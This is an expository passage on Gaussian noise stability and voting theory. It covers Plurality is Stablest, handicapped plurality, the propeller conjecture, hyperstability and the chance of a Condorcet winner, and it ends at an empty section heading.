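For ρ = −σ with σ > 0, the dimension theorem reduces the problem to pairs of partitions A and B of the plane, with A_i and B_i of equal measure. The aim is to minimise the probability, at correlation σ, that X is in A_i and Y is in B_i for the same i. For the sectors, B is the mirror image of A.

The steps are the same, with the inequalities reversed. On each pair of circles, the probability of a match is smallest when each candidate's two arcs are centred on opposite directions. The arc inequality becomes a lower bound with different coefficients, and averaging over the radius gives new versions of Q and R.

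Let x_i and y_i be the differences from equal shares in A and B. Their sum and difference separate the problem into two parts. With

z⁺ = (x_i + y_i)/√2 and z⁻ = (x_i − y_i)/√2,

candidate i contributes at least

½·[R(z⁺) + Q(z⁺)] + ½·[R(z⁻) − Q(z⁻)]

to the amount by which the probability exceeds L. Both brackets must be non-negative. The second has the same form as in the positive case, and z⁻ has average zero because A_i and B_i have equal measure. The first must hold for every function, including those whose average is not zero.

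This explains why balance is unnecessary here. If candidate 1 has more than a third of the plane in both partitions, the imbalance appears only in z⁺. Q is positive for a constant function, so the imbalance increases the first bracket and makes a match more likely.

A second program covers σ from 1/43 to 1/2 in 640 slices, and the 2023 theorem covers the rest. The sizes of z⁺ and z⁻ must stay below 2, and they are at most 0.824 and 1.967 respectively. The tighter bound, on z⁻, matters only because the proof uses pairs of partitions. For a single partition of the plane, B is the mirror image of A and has the same shares on every circle, so z⁻ is zero. Heilman needs general pairs because the available reduction from higher dimensions leads to pairs, and the minimising pair need not consist of a partition and its mirror image.

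### The gap from 2/5 to 1

Heilman expects that the same method could go slightly beyond 2/5, but sees no easy way to make it work for all correlations. The number h is larger than necessary because it combines all the ways the shares could vary with the radius, although only the worst one matters. Calculating the operator's size directly would give a smaller number and might extend the range of correlations.

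Even an exact calculation would not get close to ρ = 1, because the inequality Q(x) ≤ R(x) is false there. When ρ is close to 1, X and Y are close together, so on two circles where the candidates have the same shares, they fall in different sets only near a boundary point. If every candidate has a reasonable share, there are three boundary points, as there are for the sectors, and unequal shares bring almost no gain. But if one candidate takes the whole circle, there are no boundary points, and unequal shares do bring a gain. A quadratic bound that allows for the gain in the second case allows too much in the first. For shares that vary smoothly with the radius, the excess it permits is of order √(1 − ρ), while the loss from the small difference between t and s is only of order 1 − ρ, so the excess is larger when ρ is close enough to 1.

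The problem is also difficult because noise stability depends on different features of a partition as ρ changes. Near ρ = 0, it depends mostly on the partition's lowest-degree terms, which is why the centre-of-mass vectors nearly determine it. Near ρ = 1, it depends on the length of the boundary. For two candidates, one argument covers both regimes, though Heilman suggests that this may be an accident.

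If a balanced low-influence rule beats plurality in the open range, Borell's inequality limits its advantage to about 1.6 percentage points as influences approach zero. The bound reaches this maximum near ρ = 0.7 and is about half a percentage point at ρ = 0.99, where one ballot in a hundred is redrawn.

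## Candidates with unequal chances

For positive correlations, the three-candidate theorem assumes that each candidate wins a third of the time. With two candidates, the matching theorem holds for any chances of winning, provided the threshold for a majority is shifted to match. Adjusting plurality in the same way does not give the most stable rule for three or more candidates, and this failure limits the ways to prove the original conjecture.

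### Plurality with a handicap

Handicapped plurality adds a fixed bonus to each candidate's count and elects the candidate with the highest adjusted total. If a million voters choose at random among three candidates and candidate 1 starts 321 votes ahead, candidate 1 wins about half of all elections and the other two win about a quarter each. Suitable bonuses can produce any other chances of winning.

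In the Gaussian picture, a handicap moves the common corner of the simplex partition without changing its angles. In the example, the corner moves 0.454 units from the centre of the plane, directly away from candidate 1's side, so the centre now lies inside candidate 1's sector.

De and colleagues explain why this looked like the right answer. Half-spaces are optimal for both noise stability and boundary length. For three sets of nearly equal measure, the moved sectors were already known to have the shortest boundary, so it seemed natural that they would also be the most noise stable.

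Heilman and colleagues showed that the guess fails for every number of candidates k ≥ 3, every nonzero ρ strictly between −1 and 1, and every list of winning chances that are not all 1/k. For positive ρ, some other partition with the same measures is more stable than the moved simplex partition. For negative ρ, where the aim is to minimise stability, some other partition with the same measures is less stable. At ρ = 0, all partitions with the same measures are equally stable.

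Every candidate must have some chance of winning. Mossel's lecture notes state this condition explicitly (*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, 2020). If one of three candidates never wins, only two sets remain and Borell's inequality applies.

The theorem does not contradict the original conjecture. Isaksson and Mossel's version covers only balanced partitions when ρ is positive. When ρ is negative, it covers all partitions, but an unbalanced partition would refute it only if it were less stable than the centred simplex partition. The counterexamples are less stable than the *moved* simplex partition with the same measures, which is a weaker property.

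### Why straight boundaries fail

The proof starts from the boundary condition of the dimension theorem. If p_j(x) is the probability that Y lands in A_j when X = x, then in an optimal partition p_1 − p_2 must be constant along the boundary between A_1 and A_2.

Take three sectors with a common corner anywhere in the plane. Rotate the plane so that the boundary between A_1 and A_2 runs straight up from the corner, along the vertical line of points (c, t). Here c is fixed and t is the height. A_1 lies to the left of the boundary, A_2 to the right, and the part of the line below the corner runs through A_3. Let

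D(t) = p_1(c, t) − p_2(c, t).

The boundary condition directly requires D to be constant only on the part of the line above the corner, where A_1 and A_2 meet. But D is an average over the whole plane with smooth Gaussian weights, so it is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. Heilman and colleagues prove that D is analytic by extending t to complex numbers. An analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so D would have to be constant along the whole line.

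Now compare the two ends of the line, taking ρ positive. Far up, Y is almost certain to miss A_3, and all that matters is the side of the line on which it falls. The horizontal coordinate of Y is normal with mean ρc and variance 1 − ρ², so

D(t) → 2Φ(c·√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))) − 1 as t → ∞.

Far down, Y almost certainly lands in A_3, so p_1 and p_2 both tend to zero, and so does D. The two limits agree only if c = 0, meaning the line passes through the centre of the plane. For negative ρ, the two ends are swapped and the conclusion is the same.

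The same reasoning applies to the other two boundaries, so all three lines pass through the centre and the corner is there. The limits also show that p_1, p_2 and p_3 are equal at the corner. When X is at the centre, Y is a standard Gaussian vector multiplied by √(1 − ρ²). Shrinking the plane towards the centre does not change a sector with its corner there, so p_j at the centre is the measure of A_j, and the three measures are equal.

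This argument holds for any angles below 180 degrees, so widening one sector and narrowing the others cannot repair handicapped plurality. With more candidates, the argument is much the same, but flat faces replace the half-lines.

With two candidates, the boundary is a line with no corner and no third set at either end, so the difference p_1 − p_2 is constant along it wherever the line lies. A shifted threshold therefore causes no problem.

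The argument also relies on noise acting at long range, since the value of p_j at one point depends on the whole plane. The length of a boundary is the sum of the lengths of its pieces, and the length of each piece doesn't depend on anything far away. Shifted simplex partitions can therefore have the least boundary for unequal measures without being the most stable at any fixed ρ.

### An election with chances of a half, a quarter and a quarter

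In the example with the 321-vote head start, the boundary between candidates 1 and 2 lies on a line about 0.39 from the centre. At ρ = 0.5, the difference p_1 − p_2 is 0.142 at the corner and rises steadily towards 0.180 far out. Moving outwards reduces candidate 3's probability, and more of that probability goes to candidate 1 than to candidate 2 because Y is centred on candidate 1's side of the line.

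Because the difference varies along the boundary, moving the boundary can raise the noise stability without changing the chances of winning. Candidate 1 gets a thin strip of candidate 2's region far from the corner, and candidate 2 gets a strip of equal measure from candidate 1 near the corner. The boundary between candidates 1 and 3 can be improved in the same way. The boundary between 2 and 3 already lies on a line through the centre, and by symmetry it can stay there. The favourite's region should therefore be narrower than a 120-degree sector near the corner and wider further out, with boundaries that bend away from the favourite as they leave the corner.

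Moving outwards along the boundary between candidates 1 and 2 means that candidate 3 falls further behind in votes. So the favourite's head start should vary, from below 321 when all three candidates are close together to above 321 when one of the rivals is far behind.

For small positive ρ, the improvement can be estimated from the centre-of-mass vectors m_1, m_2 and m_3 of the three sets. The noise stability is 0.375 + ρ·(|m_1|² + |m_2|² + |m_3|²), plus terms of order ρ². The sum in brackets is about 0.327 for handicapped plurality. It rises to about 0.329 if the favourite's sector widens to 137 degrees and the corner moves closer to the centre to keep the chances the same. The corresponding voting rule gives candidate 1 a head start of about 220 votes plus 16% of the stronger rival's lead over the weaker one. When ρ is small enough, this rule beats handicapped plurality by only about 0.002ρ,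 and it is still not optimal because its boundaries are straight.

There is also a ceiling on the gain. At ρ = 0.5, handicapped plurality returns the same winner with probability about 0.561. Applying Borell's inequality to each candidate separately shows that no low-influence rule with these chances can do appreciably better than 0.574. (Three parallel strips, with the favourite's at one end, satisfy the boundary condition exactly but manage only 0.527.)

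### Slightly biased voters

In the voting version of their theorem, Heilman and colleagues use ordinary plurality, with no handicap, and let the voters lean slightly towards some candidates, by amounts of order 1/√n. A corrupted ballot is redrawn from the same uneven distribution. In the limit of many voters, this is the same Gaussian problem as before.

To match the example, each of a million voters would choose candidate 1 with probability 0.33355 and each of the other candidates with probability 0.33323. Candidate 1 then wins about half the time under ordinary plurality. For three candidates and positive ρ, they prove that some other sequence of rules gives each candidate the same limiting chance of winning as plurality does, gives each voter vanishing influence, and has strictly higher noise stability in the limit. To build such rules, they approximate a better partition of the plane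 by finitely many rectangles and elect a candidate according to which rectangle contains the vote totals.

A bias of about a fiftieth of a percentage point per voter is far too small for a poll to detect, but it matters because random votes produce a near tie. Among a million voters, a lean of a few hundred votes is enough to make one candidate a clear favourite. If the bias per voter stayed fixed as the electorate grew, the favourite would win almost every time and noise would hardly matter.

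### What the best rule looks like

Nobody appears to have found the optimum for any list of unequal chances in which three or more candidates can win. Heilman and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they had no conjecture for it. They proved that a better partition exists, but their theorem gives neither the partition nor the size of the improvement.

For three candidates and positive ρ, the dimension theorem of Heilman and Tarter shows that the optimal partition is a partition of the plane. The approximate search methods of De and colleagues and of Ghazi and colleagues also apply, but they are impractical.

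The best partition must also change shape with ρ. If a single partition were optimal for every ρ close to 1, it would have the least boundary and so be a moved simplex partition, which the counterexample rules out. The centred sectors don't need to change shape, because by symmetry they satisfy the boundary condition for every ρ.

Heilman and colleagues solved one special case exactly, in which one rule counts the original ballots and another counts the corrupted ones. Under the first rule, each of three candidates wins a third of the time. Under the second, candidates 1 and 3 each win half the time and candidate 2 never wins. For positive ρ, the two winners are most likely to match when the first rule cuts the plane into three parallel strips and the second cuts it in half along a parallel line. Candidate 2 cannot contribute to a match, and Borell's inequality gives the best arrangement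 for each of the other two. The same pair of rules achieves both arrangements, which does not happen when all three candidates can win both counts.

### What this rules out for proofs

If an argument that plurality is optimal for equal chances would also work for unequal chances, it must contain a mistake. Heilman therefore concludes that a valid proof must use some property that only partitions into equal measures have.

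This is a severe restriction, because the proofs for two candidates pass through unbalanced partitions even when they start from a balanced one. This happens in the heat-flow proof and also in the proof by induction on the number of voters, which fixes one vote at a time. Once some votes are fixed, the rule for the remaining voters is usually unbalanced. In Eldan's proof, the probability that a Brownian motion ends in the set varies between 0 and 1 as the motion proceeds. With two candidates, a half-space is optimal at every stage, but with three, the corresponding step would need the optimum for unequal measures, which is unknown.

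Heilman's 2026 proof avoids this problem because each centred sector takes up exactly a third of every circle about the centre. Moved sectors lack this property. In the example above, every circle of radius less than 0.39 lies entirely in the favourite's region, while on very large circles the favourite's share is close to a third. The method therefore does not favour such a partition.

In 2022 Heilman had proposed another way to use equal measures, with a condition called *hyperstability*. A partition is hyperstable if it passes the first and second variation tests at a given ρ and the boundary condition still holds after an infinitesimal change in ρ. Only partitions into equal measures can be hyperstable. The condition lets a proof stretch a partition away from the centre, much as the proof of the dimension theorem slides it sideways. The second derivative of noise stability contains the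 factor 1/ρ − 1 for a slide and 1/ρ² − 1 for a stretch. The stretch also produces an extra term, which hyperstability removes.

Heilman proved that if every most stable balanced partition is hyperstable, then the simplex partition is optimal for three and for four candidates at every ρ between 0 and 1. For three candidates, this would settle the remaining values of ρ, between 2/5 and 1. But nobody has shown that the most stable partitions are hyperstable, and doing so may be as hard as proving the conjecture itself.

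## Four or more candidates

With four candidates, the simplex partition cuts three-dimensional space into four cones around the corners of a regular tetrahedron. By the dimension theorem, three dimensions are enough to find the best balanced partition at positive correlations. But nobody appears to have proved that the tetrahedral partition is best at any fixed correlation other than the trivial values 0 and 1, and in October 2026 Heilman still listed the case of four or more sets as open. The evidence comes mostly from the two ends of the range of positive correlations, where the question reduces to a simpler geometry problem, and a conditional theorem covers the correlations in between.

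One natural alternative to plurality combines two majority votes. Suppose candidates 1 and 2 come from the north and 3 and 4 from the south, while 1 and 3 are old and 2 and 4 are young. The rule elects the candidate who belongs to both the region and the age group that received more votes. In a large electorate the two majorities are independent, so the winner stays the same with probability (1 − arccos(ρ)/π)². At ρ = 0.9 this is 0.733, while plurality achieves about 0.75. Borell's inequality, applied to each candidate separately, shows that no balanced low-influence rule can do appreciably better than 0.772, so any such rule could beat plurality at this correlation by at most about two percentage points.

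### Correlations near 0

When ρ is small, the joint density of the Gaussian vectors X and Y is almost the product of their separate densities:

φ_N(x)·φ_N(y)·(1 + ρ x·y + terms of order ρ²).

Integrate this over all pairs of points that both lie in A_i. The first term gives μ_i², where μ_i is the Gaussian measure of A_i. The second gives ρ|m_i|², because the centre-of-mass vector m_i is the integral of x over A_i. Adding up the sets, the noise stability is

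Σ μ_i² + ρ · Σ |m_i|² + terms of order ρ².

For a balanced partition the constant term is always 1/k, so for small ρ the comparison depends on the *slope*, Σ |m_i|².

For plurality, let a_1, …, a_k be the unit vectors at the centres of the cones. By symmetry, m_i = c·a_i for some number c that is the same for every cone. To find c, calculate the average of the largest of the products a_1·X, …, a_k·X in two ways. The largest product belongs to the cone that contains X, so the average is Σ a_i·m_i = kc. The products are also standard normal variables, and any two of them have correlation −1/(k − 1). Independent standard normal scores have exactly this joint distribution after we subtract their mean and multiply by √(k/(k − 1)). Since the mean of the scores averages zero, the largest product has average √(k/(k − 1))·M, where M is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal variables.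 Therefore c = M/√(k(k − 1)), and plurality's slope is

kc² = M²/(k − 1).

Plurality's slope at ρ = 0 is 0.318 for two candidates, 0.358 for three and 0.353 for four, and it keeps falling as more candidates are added. With four candidates, the two-question rule has slope 1/π, or about 0.318, so plurality is more stable when ρ is small and positive.

### Why a fourth set does not increase the slope

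In 2008 Khot and Naor asked how large the slope can be if a partition may have any number of sets, of any measures, in any dimension. The question came from a clustering problem in machine learning. Their *propeller conjecture* is that the maximum is 9/(8π), or about 0.358, which the three 120-degree sectors reach. It implies that allowing a fourth set does not increase the maximum.

Khot and Naor settled the cases of two and three sets. In 2013 Heilman, Jagannath and Naor proved the case of four sets with a computer search over a fine grid. OpenAI published a proof for any number of sets in 2026, in a collection called *Sharing AI Progress on Mathematics*. Heilman, who already had a longer proof, simplified OpenAI's proof in October with the help of GPT 6. The new paper also replaces the computer search for four sets with an argument by hand.

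The proof starts from the effect of merging two sets:

|m_i + m_j|² = |m_i|² + |m_j|² + 2m_i·m_j.

If m_i and m_j form an acute angle, merging sets i and j increases the slope. All the angles between these vectors must therefore be obtuse in an optimal partition (a separate argument excludes right angles). Each point x must also belong to the set with the largest m_i·x. The tetrahedral partition satisfies both conditions, so they don't prove that it is worse than the three sectors.

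For four sets, Heilman considers a sphere around the centre, which the partition cuts into four triangles, with four corners and six edges in total. The corners can be treated as beads that slide on the sphere, and each edge as a rubber band that pulls with a force proportional to its length. The second test above is then equivalent to the forces on every bead balancing. Exactly two arrangements balance, apart from those where the beads all lie on one great circle. One is the regular tetrahedron, with slope 0.353. In the other, one set has about 12% of the measure and the other three have about 29% each, and the slope is 0.351. Both slopes are below 0.358.

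For five or more sets, Heilman compares the measures of the sets with the rescaled squared lengths |m_i|², both of which add up to 1. Each set's measure must be at least 0.88 times its rescaled squared length, and proportionally much more if its vector is short. So many of the vectors are short that these minimum measures add up to more than 1.

The theorem does not contradict Plurality is Stablest for four candidates, although three sectors have a larger slope than four cones. Using the sectors would give candidate 4 no chance of winning, which the balance condition forbids when ρ is positive. When ρ is negative, the conjecture allows a candidate to have no chance, but the aim is then to minimise noise stability. Leaving out a candidate raises the constant term from 1/4 to 1/3, which is too much for the slightly larger slope to offset when ρ is close to 0. For either sign of ρ, the voting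 problem therefore depends on the largest slope among partitions into sets of equal measure.

### The slope with equal measures

The propeller theorem still limits how far a balanced rule can beat plurality to first order. With four candidates, any balanced rule with small influences has a slope of at most about 0.358, which exceeds plurality's by at most about 0.005. When the number of candidates k is large, comparing each set with a half-space of measure 1/k gives a tighter limit.

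| Candidates | M | Plurality's slope | Proved upper limit for balanced partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| 3 | 0.846 | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| 4 | 1.029 | 0.353 | 0.358 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 0.338 | 0.358 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 0.263 | 0.308 |

Another recent theorem rules out a large class of rivals. *Stochastic Domination of Gaussian Maxima* (Mulgund, 2026) proves that the expected maximum of k standard normal variables is largest when every pair has correlation −1/(k − 1). The result settles an old question about sending one of k signals of equal energy over a noisy channel by showing that the best signals are the corners of a regular simplex. The result also has a version for the proof checker Lean.

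To apply it here, take a partition whose centre-of-mass vectors all have the same length r, and let u_i = m_i/r. The slope is kr², which equals r·Σ u_i·m_i. The sum Σ u_i·m_i is the average of u_i·X over random X, where i is the set that contains X. It cannot exceed the expected maximum of all the products u_i·X, and by Mulgund's theorem that maximum is at most √(k/(k − 1))·M. Hence

kr² ≤ r·√(k/(k − 1))·M.

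Solving for r gives a slope kr² of at most M²/(k − 1), the slope for plurality. Any balanced partition with a larger slope must therefore have centre-of-mass vectors of unequal lengths.

Parts of equal measure can have vectors of unequal length. For example, if four parallel strips have equal measure, the vectors of the outer strips are about four times as long as those of the inner ones, though the slope of this partition is only 0.215. When the lengths are free to vary, the propeller theorem shows that shrinking one vector to zero and lengthening the other three gives a larger slope. It is not known whether unequal lengths can also increase the slope when all the measures must stay equal. Heilman writes that this version of the problem still seems out of reach of current methods.

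As with three candidates, a solution would be only the first step towards a proof at a fixed ρ.

### Correlations near 1

When ρ is close to 1, noise stability depends on how often the small random step from X to Y crosses a boundary. Along a flat piece of boundary, the probability of a crossing is the area of the piece, weighted by the Gaussian density, times the average length of the step perpendicular to it. Therefore

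P(X and Y fall in different sets) ≈ (2/√π) · B · √(1 − ρ),

where B is the total weighted area of the boundaries.

For the simplex partition, B = M/√2, so the same number M determines plurality's stability at both ends of the range. This follows from computing Σ a_i·m_i in two ways. The earlier calculation gave √(k/(k − 1))·M. Integration by parts turns each m_i into a sum over the faces of A_i, in which each face contributes its weighted area times its inward unit normal, and this gives B·√(2k/(k − 1)).

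If a small share s of the ballots is redrawn, plurality with four candidates therefore changes its winner with probability about 0.82√s, compared with 0.68√s for three candidates. The two-question rule changes its winner with probability about 0.90√s, because its boundary is two full planes.

Milman and Neeman (2018) proved in *The Gaussian Multi-Bubble Conjecture* that the simplex partition has the smallest possible B for any number of sets k, provided the space has at least k − 1 dimensions. Their theorem covers all positive measures, and if the measures are unequal, the best partition is a simplex partition with its centre moved. The best partition is always unique up to rotation and changes of measure zero. They knew of no earlier result for four or more sets, even a partial one.

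Their proof considers all lists of measures at once. Let I(v) be the least boundary for a list of measures v, and let J(v) be the boundary of the moved simplex partition with those measures. Clearly I ≤ J. If one of the measures is zero, the problem has one set fewer, so by induction I = J there. The main step is an inequality for the matrix H_I of second derivatives of I, with its sign reversed:

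trace(H_I^{−1}) ≤ 2I,

with equality when J replaces I. Now suppose that J is larger than I somewhere, and look at the list v where the difference J − I is greatest. At a maximum, J must curve downward at least as sharply as I in every direction, so H_J is at least as large as H_I and its inverse is at most as large. Comparing the traces gives 2J ≤ 2I at this v, which contradicts the assumption that J is larger.

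To prove the inequality for I, Milman and Neeman deform the best partition and track how its boundary and measures change. If the partition varies in k − 1 directions, sliding it is enough, much as in the dimension theorem for noise stability. But they cannot rule out in advance that it varies in fewer directions, which would leave too few slides. So they build deformations that push each set inward separately, and use them to show that the best partition's boundaries are all flat.

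This method does not carry over to noise stability at a fixed ρ, because it compares the simplex partition with other partitions at every list of measures, and the moved simplex partition is not the most stable when the measures are unequal.

The theorem also does not settle the question for any fixed ρ. It shows that plurality is more stable than any given balanced rival with a larger boundary once ρ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the rival, and there are infinitely many rivals, some with a boundary only slightly larger than the minimum. Away from ρ = 1, the corners where several sets meet also affect the result. At ρ = 0.9, the formula above predicts that four-candidate plurality changes its winner 26.0% of the time, while the simulated rate was 25.1%. A rival could also change shape as ρ changes, as the best partition does when the candidates have unequal chances.

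### Four sets on a sphere

The 2026 proof for three candidates starts by rearranging the sets into arcs on circles around the origin, which leaves the 120-degree sectors unchanged. For four candidates, the circles become spheres in three-dimensional space, and this first step fails.

Among regions of a given area on a sphere, a round cap is the most likely to contain both of two nearby random points. The tetrahedral cones meet the sphere in triangles instead. Replacing each triangle with a cap of the same area increases stability, so the resulting upper bound is higher than plurality's true value.

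Four caps, each with a quarter of the sphere's area, do not tile the sphere. Each cap extends 60 degrees from its centre. The edges of the corresponding triangle are only 54.7 degrees from the centre at their nearest points, so neighbouring caps overlap. The triangle's corners are 70.5 degrees away, so the caps leave gaps around them. For small ρ, the caps give a slope of 9/(8π) ≈ 0.358, which happens to equal the propeller constant, while the tetrahedral partition gives 0.353. A bound based on caps therefore can't prove that the tetrahedral partition is optimal.

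The proof requires a way to rearrange four non-overlapping sets into four non-overlapping spherical triangles without making the partition less stable. Heilman found no such result in the literature and no general strategy for proving one, and calls this the main obstruction. Some of the other steps carry over readily.

Mathematicians know how to divide a sphere into four regions of given areas with the shortest total border, a result that *The Structure of Isoperimetric Bubbles on ℝⁿ and 𝕊ⁿ* (2022) credits to Lawlor. But the border determines noise stability only when the two random points are very close together. At moderate correlations the points can lie far apart, so the rearrangement would have to hold at every distance.

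### What hyperstability would prove

Heilman's hyperstability condition offers a way around this rearrangement. To state it exactly, take a partition into k sets of measure 1/k and deform it smoothly, with a parameter s that starts at 0, so that all the measures stay fixed. Let S be its noise stability. The partition is hyperstable at ρ if every such deformation satisfies three conditions at s = 0:

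- dS/ds = 0;
- d²S/ds² ≤ 0;
- d²S/(ds dρ) = 0.

Every optimal partition satisfies the first two conditions, so only the third is an extra assumption.

Suppose that, at a given positive ρ, all the most stable balanced partitions into three or four sets are hyperstable. Then they are all simplex partitions, up to changes of measure zero. A version of this result for pairs of partitions covers negative correlations.

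The assumption is at least plausible, because the simplex partition satisfies the third condition. Each boundary between two of its cones lies in a mirror plane that swaps them, so when X is on that boundary, Y is equally likely to land in either cone, whatever the value of ρ. If the simplex partition is the only optimum, the assumption is therefore true. This makes the assumption equivalent, for three and four sets, to the conjecture together with uniqueness. It is no weaker than the conjecture, but it concerns a local property of the best partitions instead of a comparison with all possible partitions.

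The proof adds one coordinate, t, and extends the partition unchanged along it. It then stretches the partition away from the centre where t is positive and shrinks it where t is negative, in proportion to t. The changes in measure cancel. The second derivative of noise stability has two parts. One is a positive multiple of

(1/ρ − 1) · Σ_{i<j} ∫ h_ij(x)·(x·u_ij(x))²·φ_N(x) dx,

in the notation of the dimension theorem, where u_ij is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary and h_ij is positive almost everywhere on it. The other part depends on how the chances of landing in each set change with ρ, and the purpose of hyperstability is to remove it. What remains cannot be negative, while optimality requires that it not be positive. It must therefore be zero, so x·u_ij(x) = 0 along the boundaries. Every boundary then runs straight out from the centre, and the sets are cones.

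The last step is to identify the cones. When X is at the centre, Y is equally likely to land in any of the sets, because they are cones of equal measure. By the first variation condition, Y must then be equally likely to land in either of two neighbouring sets wherever X lies on their shared boundary. Heilman argues that each set must therefore be the mirror image of its neighbour. If two sets had more than one mirror between them, combining two reflections would give a rotation that leaves each set unchanged, and the problem would reduce to fewer dimensions. With a single mirror for each pair, the only possibilities are three 120-degree sectors or four tetrahedral cones.

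This last step fails with five or more sets. The mirror argument requires the boundaries between the cones to be flat, which Heilman expects but has not proved. So for five or more candidates, even assuming that all the best partitions are hyperstable is not yet enough to prove the conjecture.

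## Ranked ballots: the chance that one candidate beats all others

Plurality is Stablest is mostly open for four or more candidates, but a related question about ranked ballots has been fully answered for any number of candidates. Each voter ranks all k candidates, and a two-candidate rule f decides the contest between each pair. A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate who beats every other candidate. Among rules f that give every voter little influence, majority makes a Condorcet winner most likely.

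For candidates a and b, let x^{a>b} be the list with entry 1 for each voter who ranks a above b and −1 for each voter who ranks b above a. The rule f returns 1 if a wins on this list and 0 if b wins. Isaksson and Mossel require that the result between a and b depend only on how voters rank these two candidates (independence of irrelevant alternatives) and that renaming the candidates not matter (neutrality). Every pair then uses the same f, and f(−x) = 1 − f(x), so if all voters switch sides, the result switches too. Any such f is therefore balanced. Majority with an odd number of voters and dictator rules both meet these conditions.

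In 1785 Condorcet pointed out that majority can fail to produce a winner. Take three voters with these rankings, best candidate first:

- Voter 1: a, b, c
- Voter 2: c, a, b
- Voter 3: b, c, a

Voters 1 and 2 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 3 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Each candidate beats one rival and loses to the other, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more candidates, the only rules f that never produce a cycle are dictators and reversed dictators, so replacing majority with another rule does not solve the problem.

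The theorem guarantees that some list of ballots leads to a cycle, but it doesn't establish how common such lists are. To measure that, we assume each voter independently draws a random ranking, with all k! orderings equally likely.

### Three candidates and a correlation of one third

Nobody corrupts any ballots in this model. Noise stability comes in because a voter's opinion on "a over b" partly predicts the same voter's opinion on "a over c". The six rankings of three candidates show how strong the link is:

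| Ranking | a over b | a over c |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | yes | yes |
| a, c, b | yes | yes |
| b, a, c | no | yes |
| c, a, b | yes | no |
| b, c, a | no | no |
| c, b, a | no | no |

The two answers agree in four of the six rankings and differ in two, so their correlation is 4/6 − 2/6 = 1/3. A two-candidate ballot corrupted at ρ = 1/3 also stays the same with probability 2/3. The list x^{a>c} therefore has the same relation to x^{a>b} as a copy corrupted at ρ = 1/3 has to the original.

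Let X be a uniformly random list of two-candidate votes and Y its corrupted copy at ρ = 1/3. Candidate a beats both rivals with probability E[f(X)f(Y)]. The same holds for b and c, and there can be only one Condorcet winner, so the three probabilities add up:

P(some candidate beats both others) = 3·E[f(X)f(Y)].

Gil Kalai published this formula in 2002. With three candidates, it also gives the chance of a consistent ranking, because once one candidate beats both others, the contest between those two determines second and third place. In the notation of the earlier sections, the right-hand side is (3/2)·S_{1/3}(f), since f is equally likely to return 1 on both lists or 0 on both.

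Condorcet's example can be used to check the formula. Majority of three has noise stability 0.6296 at ρ = 1/3, so the formula gives a 17/18 chance that one candidate beats all others. Direct counting gives the same result. A cycle occurs only when the three voters hold the three rankings in the example, or the three reversed ones, in any order. These make up 12 of the 216 possible lists of rankings, so the chance of a cycle is 1/18.

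Kalai's formula also proves Arrow's theorem for neutral rules. No balanced rule has noise stability above 2/3 at this correlation, and only dictators and reversed dictators reach it, so only they guarantee a candidate who beats all others. Kalai also proved a robust version. As O'Donnell describes it, a rule that produces a cycle with probability at most δ must agree with a dictator or reversed dictator on all but a share of order δ of vote lists. Kalai's argument required balance. Mossel removed that requirement in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (2009), but with a weaker link between the probability of a cycle and the share of disagreement.

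For majority in a very large electorate, the chance of a Condorcet winner among three candidates tends to

(3/2)·(1 − arccos(1/3)/π) ≈ 0.912.

Guilbaud found this limit in 1952. The chance of a cycle therefore does not vanish as the electorate grows, but tends to about 8.8%.

Majority is Stablest shows that no low-influence rule does appreciably better than majority. Kalai had conjectured this for rules in which an extra vote never hurts a candidate and all voters play equivalent roles. Together, these requirements are essentially stronger than low influence.

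A Condorcet winner is less likely under a two-stage vote than under a simple majority vote. Suppose a country has many equally large states, each state decides every head-to-head contest by majority, and the candidate who carries more states wins the contest. No voter has noticeable influence, but the chance of a Condorcet winner falls to about 0.854. The worst possible rules come close to 0.75, the chance if a coin toss decided each of the three contests.

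### Four candidates from the same formula

With four candidates, a Condorcet winner must win three contests. Let q = E[f(X)f(Y)] be the chance that candidate 1 wins two given contests, and let p be the chance of winning all three. Reversing every ballot turns three wins into three losses, so candidate 1 also loses all three with probability p. Inclusion and exclusion gives the chance of three losses as

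p = 1 − 3·(1/2) + 3q − p.

So 2p = 3q − 1/2, and the chance that one of the four candidates beats the other three is 4p = 6q − 1. The three-candidate chance is 3q, so the four-candidate chance is twice that, minus 1. For majority rule in a large electorate, this is 2 × 0.9123 − 1 ≈ 0.825.

The relation holds for every neutral f and any number of voters. The rule that is best for three candidates is therefore also best for four, and Majority is Stablest applies to both cases. With five candidates the calculation fails because the chance of winning all four contests appears on both sides of the equation with the same sign and cancels.

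According to *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025), May and Fishburn obtained the limiting probability for four candidates from a recurrence relation in the early 1970s, and Gehrlein and Fishburn later found explicit formulas for five to seven. Niemi and Weisberg treated the general case in 1968. These results concern majority. Isaksson and Mossel needed a new inequality to compare majority with every other low-influence rule for five or more candidates.

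### From random rankings to k − 1 Gaussian vectors

Candidate 1 is a Condorcet winner if f returns 1 on all the lists x^{1>2}, …, x^{1>k}. Any three candidates in a random ranking of k are in random order, so each voter's entries in any two of these lists still have correlation 1/3. Entries from different voters are independent.

Under majority, candidate 1 wins every contest when its leads over all k − 1 rivals are positive. By the central limit theorem, these leads divided by √n tend to standard normal variables N_2, …, N_k, any two of which have correlation 1/3. The limiting chance that candidate 1 wins every contest is therefore the probability that N_2, …, N_k are all positive.

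The replacement argument from the Gaussian section also works here for a general low-influence rule. Each voter now contributes k − 1 related votes, and the argument replaces all of them at once with k − 1 normal variables with the same variances and correlations. A random ranking contains more information than its pairwise correlations, but the extra information has almost no effect on the result when influences are low.

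The argument first smooths f slightly. This step requires that a voter's other answers never completely determine the answer on candidate 1 against candidate 2. Random rankings meet this condition, because even if we know how the voter ranks candidate 1 against every candidate except 2, candidate 2 may still be above or below candidate 1. Each combination of answers has probability at least 1/k!.

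After the replacement and some rounding, f becomes a set A in n-dimensional space with Gaussian measure 1/2. The lists become Gaussian vectors G_2, …, G_k, and candidate 1 beats candidate j if G_j lies in A. In each coordinate, any two of these vectors have correlation 1/3. The problem is now to find the A that maximizes the probability that all k − 1 vectors land in it.

### The Exchangeable Gaussians Theorem

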